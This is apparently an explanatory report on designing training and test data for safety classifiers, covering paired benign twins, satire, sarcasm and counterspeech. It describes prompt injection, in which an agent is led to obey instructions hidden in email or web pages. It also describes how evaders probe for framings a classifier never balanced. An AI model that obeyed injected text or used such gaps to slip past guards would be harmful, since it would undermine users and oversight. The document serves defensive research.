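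- A benign prompt has drifted into usable instructions for harm.
- The generating model has refused the task, and the pipeline has stored its refusal as if it were a user's prompt.
- The text is empty, malformed or too vague.

A second model also compares prompts with the policy and rewrites those that no longer match it. Checking for usable instructions is especially important because a "benign" twin that asked for practical help with arson would train the classifier to allow such requests. The twin must also have enough in common with the harmful prompt to help the classifier learn the boundary between harmful and benign requests.

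The finished dataset has 1,259,451 records, of which 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are boundary cases and 17.2% are ordinary benign examples. Every narrow kind of harm has a benign counterpart, but not every individual record is paired. The pool from which the developers compiled the release had 231,231 paired records.

Nearly all nine angles are scholarly or professional, so they leave little room for everyday questions asked without a research purpose, such as which liquid lights a barbecue fastest. The policy's separate section of harmless uses covers some everyday language, such as "kill it in the market", and the arson entry mentions campfires. A developer copying the method should still add benign twins that ask a plain question and give no reason.

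### HaloGuard's results

HaloGuard has two versions, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Across seven benchmarks of user prompts, the smaller model averaged an F1 of 90.9 and the larger one 92.1, compared with 87.0 for the best other open guard tested. The table shows the larger model's results, and its last column shows whether the developers used prompts from each benchmark's training portion, or from its companion training set, as style samples and hard examples.

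| Benchmark | HaloGuard 4B | Best other guard | Training portion used |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 87.4 | 81.0 | No |
| Aegis | 88.0 | 91.4 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 89.2 | 86.8 | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 84.5 | 75.6 | Yes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | No |
| HarmBench | 99.2 | 100.0 | No |
| WildGuardTest | 96.2 | 88.9 | Yes |

HaloGuard's developers kept the test portions out of training, but familiarity with a benchmark's style and labelling could still help. HaloGuard's two largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, where it had that familiarity. This can't explain all the results, since HaloGuard also leads on OpenAI's benchmark, which it wasn't familiar with, and trails on Aegis despite being familiar with it.

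*HaloGuard 1.0* reports a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% for the smaller model. For the larger model, it gives two conflicting pairs of figures: a false positive rate of 4.7% with a miss rate of 7.7%, and a false positive rate of 3.5% with a miss rate of 9.6%. It is therefore unclear whether the larger model flags more or fewer harmless prompts than the smaller one. On the English prompts of a separate multilingual benchmark, the false positive rates were much higher, at 22.1% for the smaller model and 16.1% for the larger, though both missed only 0.3% of harmful prompts.

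These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of the pairs, because HaloGuard also differs from the other guards in its underlying model, its policy and the rest of its data, any of which could account for its lead. The paper, including its appendices, reports no results for a version trained without the pairs. HaloGuard's developers also work for Astroware AI, which has a commercial interest in guard models, so an independent test of the pairs would be particularly useful.

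### Changing only the training data

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested matched examples directly by keeping the classifier fixed and changing its training data. Their classifiers detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. The classifiers use the agent's internal numerical state after it has read the material.

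In the standard training data, the benign examples came from the same conversations as the attacks but from different moments, so a classifier could do well by tracking how far the conversation had progressed. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of matched benign example. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injected text. A look-alike puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table gives the median share of these benign examples that the classifiers wrongly flagged, across six open AI models.

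| Added to the standard data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean examples from other moments | 45% | 94% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Adding clean examples from other moments helped much less than adding the same number of twins from the moments of the attacks, so the matching mattered as well as the amount of benign data. When training and testing used the same applications, twins from only 111 to 139 distinct moments per AI model were enough, alongside more than 12,000 existing benign examples. Twins did little to reduce errors on look-alikes, so a developer has to know which shortcuts a classifier uses before choosing what to match.

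The full version, which also added attacks in plain text and more clean conversations, flagged 17% of twins and 11% of look-alikes, down from 59% and 95%. The share flagged also fell from 81% to 33% for harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, a kind of boundary case absent from training.

In applications seen in training, the classifier raised fewer false alarms without missing more attacks. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal material, it caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 91%. But in applications absent from training, the share of plain-text attacks it caught at the default threshold fell from 89% to 58%. Its scores were lower overall in these applications, so a lower threshold might recover some of the loss.

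Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple classifier that reads only the text. Using the matched data reduced the share of look-alikes it flagged in familiar applications from 81% to 4%, so the method can work on ordinary text classifiers too. But they ran all the tests in one simulated environment, and removing an injection cleanly is easier than removing the contempt from a hateful joke while leaving the joke intact.

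Evidence on guard models is less direct. Training WildGuard without the disguised prompts lowered its F1 on such prompts by more than 8 points, and training it without prompts from real users lowered its F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. Both results favour mixing sources, but neither measures the effect of the benign look-alikes separately, and F1 does not distinguish false positives from misses.

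Another guard trained on WildGuard's data wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set that uses words like "kill" in safe contexts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* treats XSTest as unfamiliar data. However, WildGuard's developers had modelled some of their benign prompts on XSTest's ten categories, so the guard had already trained on similar cases.

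Alarming vocabulary can still cause a classifier to flag harmless examples. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector for image-and-text prompts that try to bypass an AI model's safeguards, and tests it on three sets of 218 harmless examples each: prompts with alarming wording, role-play, and images that don't quite match their text. The detector wrongly flagged 18% of the examples with alarming wording, a higher rate than for the other two sets.

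### When a benign framing becomes an excuse

Benign examples that mention research, journalism or fiction may teach a classifier to give harmful prompts lower harm scores when they use the same framing. Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts about arson. All the benign prompts and 100 of the harmful ones state a professional purpose, so 91% of the prompts that state one are benign. Training then rewards a lower harm score when a prompt states a purpose, and people with harmful aims can state one too.

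As with alarming words, the remedy is to make the framing equally common under both labels, for instance by having 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts state a purpose. *WildGuard* does this with disguises collected from real conversations, and its training data includes 11,289 harmful and 11,411 benign standalone prompts rewritten with them. HaloGuard's shared wrappers serve the same purpose. Its generator also has instructions to reject "benign" prompts that merely put a harmful request into a story, a historical setting or the past tense.

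Balancing the wrappers does not guarantee that the whole dataset is balanced. HaloGuard's benign twins already have a legal, journalistic or scientific angle before the pipeline adds any wrapper, while harmful prompts gain an educational or research pretext only if their wrapper supplies one. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports 74,419 records with such framings but does not break the count down by label. A developer can check for imbalance by counting, within each topic, how often each stated purpose occurs with each label.

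Balancing one framing may also do little for another. Kale and Vishwanath tested their classifier on benign look-alikes in two attack formats that had appeared in its training data only in real attacks. In familiar applications, it flagged 49% of them, compared with 11% of look-alikes in the format it had trained on. Over-flagging is the opposite error from accepting an excuse, but the cause is similar, because the classifier had learned about particular formats instead of a general rule. People who want to evade a classifier can look for framings that the developer never balanced. If the developer then adds only the successful evasions to the training data, the classifier learns to treat the new framing as a sign of harm and starts to flag honest users who write the same way. Each new harmful example therefore needs a benign example in the same framing.

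A fire investigator and an arsonist can send the same words, including the same claim to be an investigator, and better training data won't let a classifier tell them apart from the text alone. The policy for such cases has to depend on whether an answer would give practical help to someone with harmful aims, whatever purpose the user states. Applied consistently, this rule will block some genuine professionals unless the application can verify who they are or give them a safer partial answer.

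### Keeping both halves in the same split

If developers split a dataset into training and test sets by assigning each record at random, the harmful half of a pair may go into the training set and the benign half into the test set. The topic's vocabulary then appears in training only under the harmful label, so the classifier can learn to treat that vocabulary as a sign of harm, which the pair was meant to prevent. It may then wrongly flag the benign half, and the test will make it look worse than it is.

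Variants of the same example can distort the result in the other direction. If a benign prompt is in the training data and a translation or role-play version of it is in the test set, the classifier may get the test item right because it memorized the original, in which case the score overstates how well it will handle new topics. In both cases, the test partly measures memorization of particular topics.

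HaloGuard's pipeline groups each base prompt with its twin, its wrapped versions and all their translations, and assigns the whole group to training, evaluation or test. Searching for duplicate strings would not link a harmful prompt to its benign twin, because their texts differ. In Kale and Vishwanath's data, several attacks could share one clean moment as their twin, so the researchers dropped test attacks whose twin had appeared in training.

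Examples can also show the recognisable habits of the people who wrote them. When Vidgen and colleagues kept all the entries by certain annotators out of the training data, their classifier's performance dropped substantially. They therefore drew about half of each test set from annotators who had written none of the training examples.

A test set that includes both halves of each pair can be scored more strictly. Gardner and colleagues counted a group of related examples as correct only if the model judged every member correctly. On film reviews, a BERT model was right on 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions, but it judged both members correctly in only 77.8% of pairs. If both prompts in every arson pair contained "accelerant", a classifier that flagged every prompt with that word would get half of the prompts right but none of the pairs.

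Even a careful split between training and test data cannot reveal a pattern that the generator produces throughout the dataset. For example, if every benign twin cites a law or an agency, a classifier can pass the test by detecting citations. Gardner and colleagues kept their edited examples out of training because a model might learn simple rules from the way people had made them. A developer who trains on generated pairs can run a similar check by testing the classifier on a few hundred pairs written by people who haven't seen the generator's instructions.

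## Satire, parody and irony

Satire often can't be distinguished from harmful content by its text alone, because a satirist may state a prejudice in full to ridicule it and leave readers to work out that the statement isn't serious. In a matched pair of harmful and benign prompts about arson, the two prompts ask for different things, so a classifier can find the difference in the text. Parody imitates a particular work, person or genre, and in sarcasm the intended meaning differs from the literal one.

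The clue that a text isn't meant literally may be its publisher, its format or something the audience already knows. *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features* (2017) points out that readers without the cultural background can miss subtle satire. In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) quote a reply on the Turkish discussion site Ekşi Sözlük. In a thread titled "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?", a user wrote, "Minibus drivers and taxi drivers rule the world." Readers who see the title can tell that the reply makes fun of the question. In another thread, about Syrians on a beach, a user asked whether people worn out by war shouldn't enjoy the sea a little. The words sound sympathetic, but annotators judged the post to be hateful sarcasm. A classifier that relies on literal wording could flag the harmless joke because of the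 thread's title and miss the hateful post.

### The "Two Buttons" case

In December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a comment containing a well-known cartoon of a sweating figure choosing between two red buttons, with the figure's face replaced by a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." Two moderators reviewed the comment and disagreed about whether it broke the rule against hate speech or the rule against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed the comment under the cruelty rule, then upheld the removal on appeal under the hate speech rule, without telling the user that the reason had changed.

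*“Two buttons” meme* explains why the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews such decisions, overturned Facebook's removal of the comment. Facebook had argued that the sweating figure might be embracing the statements. The majority of the Board replied that people normally use this meme to expose a contradiction. They also considered the flag, the "thinking face" emoji above the cartoon and the Turkish government's position on the genocide. They concluded that the user was mocking a government that denies the killings while justifying them. The comment therefore qualified for the exception for repeating hate speech in order to condemn it. A minority found the user's intent unclear. They accepted that satire can be ambiguous but thought its target should be clear.

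Almost all the evidence that persuaded the majority was outside the two sentences on the buttons. A classifier that received only those sentences would have good reason to flag them.

The majority thought the comment might also qualify for a satire exception that Facebook had never included in its public rules. Facebook had dropped a broader exception for humour after a civil rights audit, and told the Board it could not define what people find funny in a way that worked at its scale. The exception it kept covered irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity used to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions. The Board asked Facebook to publish this exception, and to give moderators enough time and access to local teams to assess satire. It also asked Facebook to tell users which rule it had enforced, let them claim an exception when they appeal, and give those appeals priority for human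 review.

Facebook agreed to publish its satire exception, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content*, and Meta's current policy on hateful conduct includes one. But Meta still had difficulty identifying satire, as a later Oversight Board case, *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), showed.

### A labelling test for jokes

Annotators can label a joke by its intended meaning without deciding whether it is funny. Metin and Keküllüoğlu's annotators worked out what a sarcastic post was meant to convey, then judged whether that meaning was hateful. They agreed more on whether a post was hateful (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.755) than on whether it was sarcastic (0.659). *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) similarly proposes that safety classifiers consider whether a piece criticises or promotes a harmful stance.

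Suppose a policy bans claims that women are inferior to men but allows satire that criticises such claims. The table shows how the policy applies to three jokes built on the claim that women are too emotional to lead.

| Kind of joke | Example | Test | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire of the prejudice | "Man who punched wall over football score warns that women are too emotional to lead" | Whom does the joke ridicule? If it ridicules people who hold the prejudice, the exception applies. | Benign |
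| Prejudice repeated for laughs | "Our new boss is a woman, so bring tissues to the budget meeting" | Does the joke rely on the stereotype without criticising it? If so, apply the rule as if the writer were serious. | Harmful |
| Abuse presented as a joke | "You'll be crying by lunch, like every woman they promote. Quit now. Just kidding!" | Delete "just kidding" and any laughing emoji. If the rest breaks the rule, the whole message does. | Harmful |

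The joke about tissues is the most likely to divide annotators. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) studies jokes of this type, which it calls disparagement humour because they belittle people through stereotypes. If a platform tolerates some of these jokes, its policy should state which ones. The speaker may also matter. If the new boss told the joke about herself, she could be mocking what she expects her colleagues to think. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* warns that strict filters can censor self-deprecating humour and satire.

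Being a genuine parody does not settle an example's label either. European copyright law has a similar limit. Under the EU Court of Justice's 2014 *Deckmyn* judgment, a parody must evoke an existing work and differ noticeably from it, but it may still lose protection if its message is discriminatory, as *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

These tests will not settle every case. When the Oversight Board considered the "Two Buttons" comment, the majority could identify whom the comment ridiculed but the minority could not, although both had the full context. Developers should avoid using such items as clear examples of either label.

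### Where satire datasets come from

Researchers have often labelled satire by its publisher. They collect articles from a satirical website such as The Onion, label them all as satire, and label everything from an ordinary newspaper as regular news. This produces thousands of examples without anyone reading them, but a few outlets can dominate the dataset. In the corpus for *Fact Checking*, a 2017 study of unreliable news, The Onion supplied 14,170 of the 14,985 satirical articles, or 95%. Newer work on related tasks still draws on few outlets. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) tests how well models explain satire, using 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Australian site The Betoota Advocate.

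Other datasets separate satire from fabricated news. *Fake News vs Satire* (Golbeck, Mauriello and colleagues, 2018) assembled 203 satirical and 283 fabricated stories about politics. *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019) used the same stories to look for differences in meaning and style beyond word choice. Part of the motivation was that platforms trying to reduce misinformation had flagged legitimate satire. Some publishers of fabricated news had also begun posing as satirists by putting small "satire" badges at the bottom of their pages, so a site's own description was not reliable evidence.

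A larger and more recent dataset has 20,000 titles of Reddit posts, half of them satirical and half misleading or manipulated. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, trained ten small language models on it, and the best classified 87.6% of titles correctly. They split the titles at random without holding out any source, so this figure does not measure how well the model would recognise satire from an unfamiliar source.

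None of these labels can replace the labels that a harmful-content classifier needs. "Satire" names a genre, and a satirical article can still be racist. If a developer marks an entire satire dataset as benign, the classifier may learn to classify hateful jokes as benign.

### When the classifier learns the outlet

McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, suspected that classifiers trained on publisher labels recognise publishers instead of satire. They saw this risk in the dataset used in *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features*, which came from 14 satirical websites and six regular ones. The training and test sets used different satirical sites but the same regular ones. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise the six regular sites and label everything else satire. It would do well on the test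 but might label an unfamiliar hoax site as satire. McHardy and colleagues could not check for this because the dataset did not record each article's source.

One German dataset has 320,219 articles from four news outlets and 9,643 from 11 satirical ones. More than half of the satire comes from a single site, Der Postillon, and "Postillon" is the third most common word in that site's articles.

Their classifier converts each article into a set of numbers, which two further components use. One predicts whether the article is satire, and the other predicts which outlet published it. To discourage the shortcut, training adjusts the shared part of the model so that its numbers help the satire prediction and hinder the outlet prediction:

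θ ← θ − η(∂*J*ₛ/∂θ − λ ∂*J*ₒ/∂θ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable values in the shared part and η for the size of each training step. *J*ₛ and *J*ₒ measure the errors in predicting satire and outlet. Each step reduces the satire error, but the minus sign before λ makes it raise the outlet error instead of reducing it. A larger λ makes this increase bigger. The table shows test-set scores out of 100.

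| Training | Satire precision | Satire recall | Satire F1 | Outlet F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99.0 | 50.1 | 66.5 | 49.3 |
| Mild correction (λ = 0.2) | 99.4 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 39.5 |
| Strong correction (λ = 0.7) | 85.0 | 42.5 | 56.6 | 0.0 |

Always guessing the most common outlet would give an outlet F1 of 37.8. The mild correction therefore removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and satire detection hardly changed. In one article from Der Postillon, the uncorrected classifier gave most weight to "dpo", the site's parody of the German news agency dpa. The corrected one gave no weight to "dpo" and some to the phrase "series of murders".

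The evidence for the correction is limited. The outlet score gives more weight to outlets with more articles, so it mostly measures how well the model distinguishes the four regular news outlets from one another. The training and test articles also came from the same 15 outlets, so the experiment did not test whether the correction helps on new outlets. Even on these 15, the classifier missed about half of the satire.

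The strong correction reduced performance on satire because each source in this dataset provides only satire or only regular news, so clues to the outlet are often clues to the label. More varied data could weaken that link. For example, the dataset includes the satire section of the newspaper *Die Welt* but none of its ordinary reporting. Adding that reporting would put the newspaper's name and house style under both labels.

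### Error rates in recent tests

Few recent studies report both how often models flag harmless jokes and how often they miss hateful ones. Metin and Keküllüoğlu's test set allows both error rates to be calculated because it labels hate and sarcasm separately. It contains 479 posts from threads about Greeks, Jews or Israelis, and refugees. Of the 201 sarcastic posts, 94 are hateful and 107 are not. The table gives the error rates implied by their published results. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B are general language models that were given a written definition of hate speech. BERTurk is a smaller Turkish model that the researchers trained on an existing hate-speech dataset.

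| Model | Harmless literal posts flagged | Harmless sarcastic posts flagged | Hateful literal posts missed | Hateful sarcastic posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 55% | 1% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 60% | 2% | 24% |
| BERTurk | 15% | 14% | 21% | 63% |

The general models wrongly flagged harmless posts and missed hateful ones more often when the posts were sarcastic, and they often mistook sarcastic political criticism for hate. BERTurk flagged about the same share of harmless posts whether or not they were sarcastic, but it missed three times as many hateful posts when they were sarcastic. Adding benign satire to BERTurk's training data would not address that weakness and could make it worse, so the data also needs examples of hateful sarcasm.

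The rates would probably differ in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose threads where hostility was likely. The general models' instructions defined hate speech differently from the annotators' guidelines, which may explain some of the errors. Both models are well behind the best available in late 2026.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different task, telling satirical from factual sentences in Romanian news. People had labelled each sentence individually. GPT-6 Luna mistook 46.6% of the factual sentences for satire and 10.0% of the satirical ones for fact. For GPT-5 mini, the rates were 28.2% and 28.0%. If a platform exempts satire, the first kind of mistake could let a false claim through, and the second could get a joke removed.

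The models received each sentence alone, with the names of people, places and organisations masked. Masking prevents a model from associating particular politicians with satire, but it also removes information that a human reader would use. Training can still help. On sentences that mixed Romanian with another language, Smădu and colleagues' training reduced the share of factual sentences that the open model Gemma 4 31B misclassified as satire from 40.6% to 22.2%. The share of satire that the model missed rose from 19.1% to 21.7%.

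They also tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, on a smaller set of mixed-language sentences. It had an average F1 of 58.3 across the two labels, compared with 61.1 for the older GPT-5. Neither model did well, and the small difference is weak evidence of which is better, because all the sentences were variants of the same 50 originals.

For memes, the available evidence is mostly individual examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a harmless joke that two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, both flagged as hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". *Moderating Harm* (2025) found the opposite error in YouTube comments, where models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all missed some harassment phrased as mock praise or jokes. The OpenAI model, for example, missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile". *Harm or Humor* (2026) provides a benchmark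 of harmful and safe humour in English and Arabic, covering text, memes and short videos, that can be used to measure both errors.

None of these studies tested a dedicated guard model. A guard would also have to classify requests for satire before the satire is written, such as a request for a parody of a dictator's speech that boasts about a massacre. HaloGuard's nine angles for benign twins include journalism and history but not satire, so a developer who copies that method should add requests for satire.

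### Choosing the examples

A dataset with 2,000 benign satirical items could take at most 100 from any one outlet, which would require at least 20 outlets. It should also include jokes by ordinary users, because polished news parody looks different from a sarcastic reply. Developers should remove outlet names, footers and in-house jokes such as "dpo" from the text. The publisher is still useful evidence of intent. Facebook's grounds for labelling content as satire included a known satirical publisher and a reasonable person's understanding that the content was satire. If the publisher's name will be available when the classifier is deployed, developers can supply it as a separate input and sometimes leave it blank in training, so that the classifier also learns to classify the text without it.

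If every joke in the training set is benign, the classifier may learn that a punchline or a laughing emoji makes a message safe. The harmful examples should therefore include jokes too, including mock sympathy, threats followed by "just kidding", and failed satire that repeats a prejudice without recognisable criticism. A joke that is merely unfunny should still be labelled benign. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* is a possible source, with 737 jokes that belittle a group. Three reviewers independently approved each joke for the collection, but a developer would still have to label them under the platform's own policy.

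Language models can write more examples, but people should check them before labelling them benign. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) compared serious headlines with satirical versions written by three models. By an automated measure, the share of headlines containing stereotypes rose from 8.5% to 13.8% with GPT-4 and roughly doubled with the other two. The study's automated ratings may not be reliable, since its toxicity measure marked more than 80% of the serious headlines as toxic. Even so, it is easy to check supposedly harmless examples for added prejudice by reading a sample.

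Annotators can record how much each label depends on context by judging the text alone, then judging it again with the image, thread and publisher. The dataset should keep both labels and note what changed the annotator's mind. For the "Two Buttons" comment, an annotator might choose "harmful" from the buttons alone and "benign" after seeing the cartoon. Items whose label changes with the image don't belong in the training data of a text-only classifier, and are better suited to human review or to a classifier that also takes the image as input.

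The test set should include satire, regular news and harmful content from outlets that are absent from training. With 20 satirical outlets, a developer could train on 15 and test on the other five. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless satire in new articles from the training outlets but 30% from the other five, it has probably learned to recognize the outlets rather than satire. The test set should also include hateful jokes from unfamiliar sources, because a classifier that accepted every joke would make no errors on harmless satire.

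## Quotation, reporting and counterspeech

People who object to a hateful remark often have to repeat it. "Stop calling immigrants vermin" and "Immigrants are vermin" contain the same insult, but only the second writer means it. Unlike a satirist, someone who quotes a remark to condemn it usually states the condemnation in the text, so a text classifier has a better chance of learning to tell the two apart.

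### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit. "The word 'bananas' has seven letters" mentions the word, and "Dan said 'bananas'" mentions it to report what Dan said. Similarly, "Immigrants are vermin" uses an insult, while "My teacher told the class that immigrants are vermin" mentions it.

Quotation marks are a poor guide to the difference. Online writers often leave them out, and the sentence about the teacher is clear without them. People also quote words they agree with, as in "My uncle always says 'Immigrants are vermin', and he's right." A classifier therefore has to determine whether the writer endorses the words, as well as whose words they are.

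Harmful content can remain harmful when it is quoted. Bomb-making instructions, for example, are just as usable inside quotation marks. Under the labelling guideline in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), annotators judge sensitive wording, the author's endorsement of harm and practical guidance separately. "The report describes a violent incident" is safe on endorsement and guidance. A text that explains how to commit fraud is unsafe on guidance even if its author doesn't recommend fraud. Quoted insults and threats can therefore go into the benign class, but quoted instructions that someone could follow should not.

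### How language models judged counterspeech

Counterspeech is speech that challenges or corrects other people's harmful speech. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used 1,826 pairs of harmful posts and replies. The hateful posts came from two existing collections, and human experts wrote the replies. The other posts contained misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, and social media users and recruited participants wrote the replies. On average, the longest run of words shared by a post and its reply was 3.44 words. For example, one post called a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy", and the reply repeated the phrase to say it was inaccurate.

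The researchers set two tasks. In the first, a model had to label a text as either using harmful language or mentioning it. In the second, a classifier had to detect hate speech or, for the vaccine posts, misinformation. The table shows some results from the second task. Perspective is a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, and HateBERT and the fake-news classifier are smaller specialised models.

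| Task | Classifier | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | HateBERT | 24.44% | 77.78% |
| Hate speech | Perspective (identity attack) | 21.11% | 33.33% |
| Hate speech | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.11% | 22.22% |
| Hate speech | GPT-4 | 8.89% | 20.00% |
| Misinformation | Fake-news classifier | 97.93% | 5.10% |
| Misinformation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.11% | 13.85% |
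| Misinformation | GPT-4 | 10.21% | 8.02% |

The fake-news classifier flagged 94.90% of the false claims and an even larger share of the replies that corrected them, so it could not tell the two apart. GPT-4 did best on both tasks, but its hate-speech figure has a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo on that task could be due to chance. Far stronger models have since replaced both GPT models.

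On the first task, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.00% of the replies to hate and 23.44% of the replies to misinformation. These rates are more than double the rates at which it wrongly flagged replies as harmful, so it often judged harm correctly even when it mistook mention for use.

The two errors still tended to occur together. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.78% of the replies where it had failed the first task, compared with 4.54% of those where it had succeeded. Most of this difference came from misinformation, where the rates were 16.03% and 4.2%. For hate speech they were 12.5% and 6.9%, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.37). One error did not necessarily cause the other, because a subtly worded reply could cause both.

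Some replies were much more likely than others to set off a wrong flag:

- **Target group:** GPT-4 flagged 12.15% of replies to hate against Jewish people but only 0.76% of replies to hate against migrants. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a similar gap. It also caught 98% of the hateful posts about Jewish people and just 54% of those about migrants, so it may simply have been readier to flag any text about some groups.
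- **Tone:** On misinformation, GPT-4's wrong flags tended to fall on replies with words such as "vaccine", "mRNA" and "please". It more often accepted replies with "fake", "lying" and "misleading". A polite correction was therefore at greater risk than an accusation.
- **Quotation marks:** GPT-4 flagged 25.00% of replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 9.84% of those that did not. The percentages suggest that only about 20 replies contained them, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

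Gligorić and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by changing GPT-4's instructions. They explained the distinction between use and mention, gave examples of each, or combined both with a request to reason step by step.

| Addition to the prompt | Replies to hate flagged | Hate missed | Replies to misinformation flagged | Misinformation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.89% | 20.00% | 10.21% | 8.02% |
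| Examples | 5.02% | 20.19% | 5.28% | 13.91% |
| Explanation | 5.41% | 20.19% | 7.33% | 10.43% |
| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.55% | 22.39% | 4.18% | 10.43% |

The full remedy removed 83% of the wrong flags on replies to hate and 59% of those on replies to misinformation, while GPT-4's miss rate on harmful posts rose by about 2.4 percentage points in each task. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on misinformation, wrong flags fell by 73%, but the model also caught 27% fewer false claims, which implies that its miss rate rose much more, from about 14% to 37%.

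These were changes to prompts, so they do not show how well training on similar examples would work. Gligorić and colleagues left further training to later research and did not ask people to rate the texts. They also warned that harmful content could escape detection by taking the form of counterspeech. They could not measure that risk with their data because every mention they tested was counterspeech, so a model that accepted all quotations, including approving ones, would have scored very well.

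### HateCheck and newer models

HateCheck, which Vidgen and colleagues used to measure the progress of their hate-speech classifier, tests counterspeech separately from other kinds of harmless text. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, several of whom complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hate to call it out.

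HateCheck has 3,728 short cases in 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain kinds of hate such as threats and slurs, and 11 contain harmless text that resembles hate. Most of the cases come from templates filled in with the names of seven groups. Five annotators judged each case, and the researchers removed every template that produced a disputed case. They left out humour because people disagreed too much about which jokes were hateful.

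One test has 173 cases that quote hate to condemn it, such as "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." Another has 141 cases that refer to hate without quoting it, such as "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." The table gives the share of these cases that four systems wrongly flagged. It also gives their results on reclaimed slurs and on all hateful cases. SiftNinja was a commercial moderation service.

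| System | Quoted to condemn | Referred to in order to condemn | Reclaimed slurs | Hateful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on 24,783 tweets | 73.4% | 70.9% | 60.5% | 24.5% |
| BERT, trained on 99,996 tweets | 67.1% | 70.2% | 66.7% | 34.5% |
| Perspective | 84.4% | 81.6% | 71.6% | 10.5% |
| SiftNinja | 20.2% | 20.6% | 81.5% | 91.0% |

Perspective missed the fewest hateful cases but flagged more than four in five condemnations of hate speech and 96.2% of harmless negations such as "No Muslim deserves to die." SiftNinja flagged far fewer condemnations because it flagged few cases of any kind.

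Röttger and colleagues suggested training on more counterspeech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs. Vidgen and colleagues included quoted attacks in their training data. Their classifier scored high on HateCheck, which suggests that better data can correct many of these errors, but the overall score does not isolate the effect of the quotations.

None of HateCheck's 18 hateful tests covers hate quoted with approval. This is an important gap, because a classifier that treated every quotation as harmless would get all 173 cases that quote hate to condemn it right.

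Newer language models score much higher. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports 98.7% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini on the English test. A high overall score can still hide a serious weakness. An error rate of 1.3% would mean about 48 mistakes in 3,728 cases, and if all of them were on quoted condemnations, the model would be wrongly flagging 28% of the test's quoted condemnations.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four models from Chinese developers in September 2026. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate speech to condemn it, or 15.6%. Its explanations identified the words as quotations but still cited the derogatory phrases as grounds for flagging them. Such a model has to learn that a quotation can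 be harmless, not just how to recognise one. These cases were not a major shared weakness, since 24 of the 26 cases that all four models got wrong were abuse of individuals or of unprotected groups.

A more detailed definition of hate speech may not help either. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tried various definitions with three small open models and found that the effects differed between models. They could rule out exposure to the test data during training for only one of the three. Other high scores on HateCheck may also reflect such exposure, since it has been public for years.

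*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that five commercial moderation services also over-flagged counterspeech and reclaimed slurs in 2024. They included services from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

### When slurs and their replacements become shortcuts

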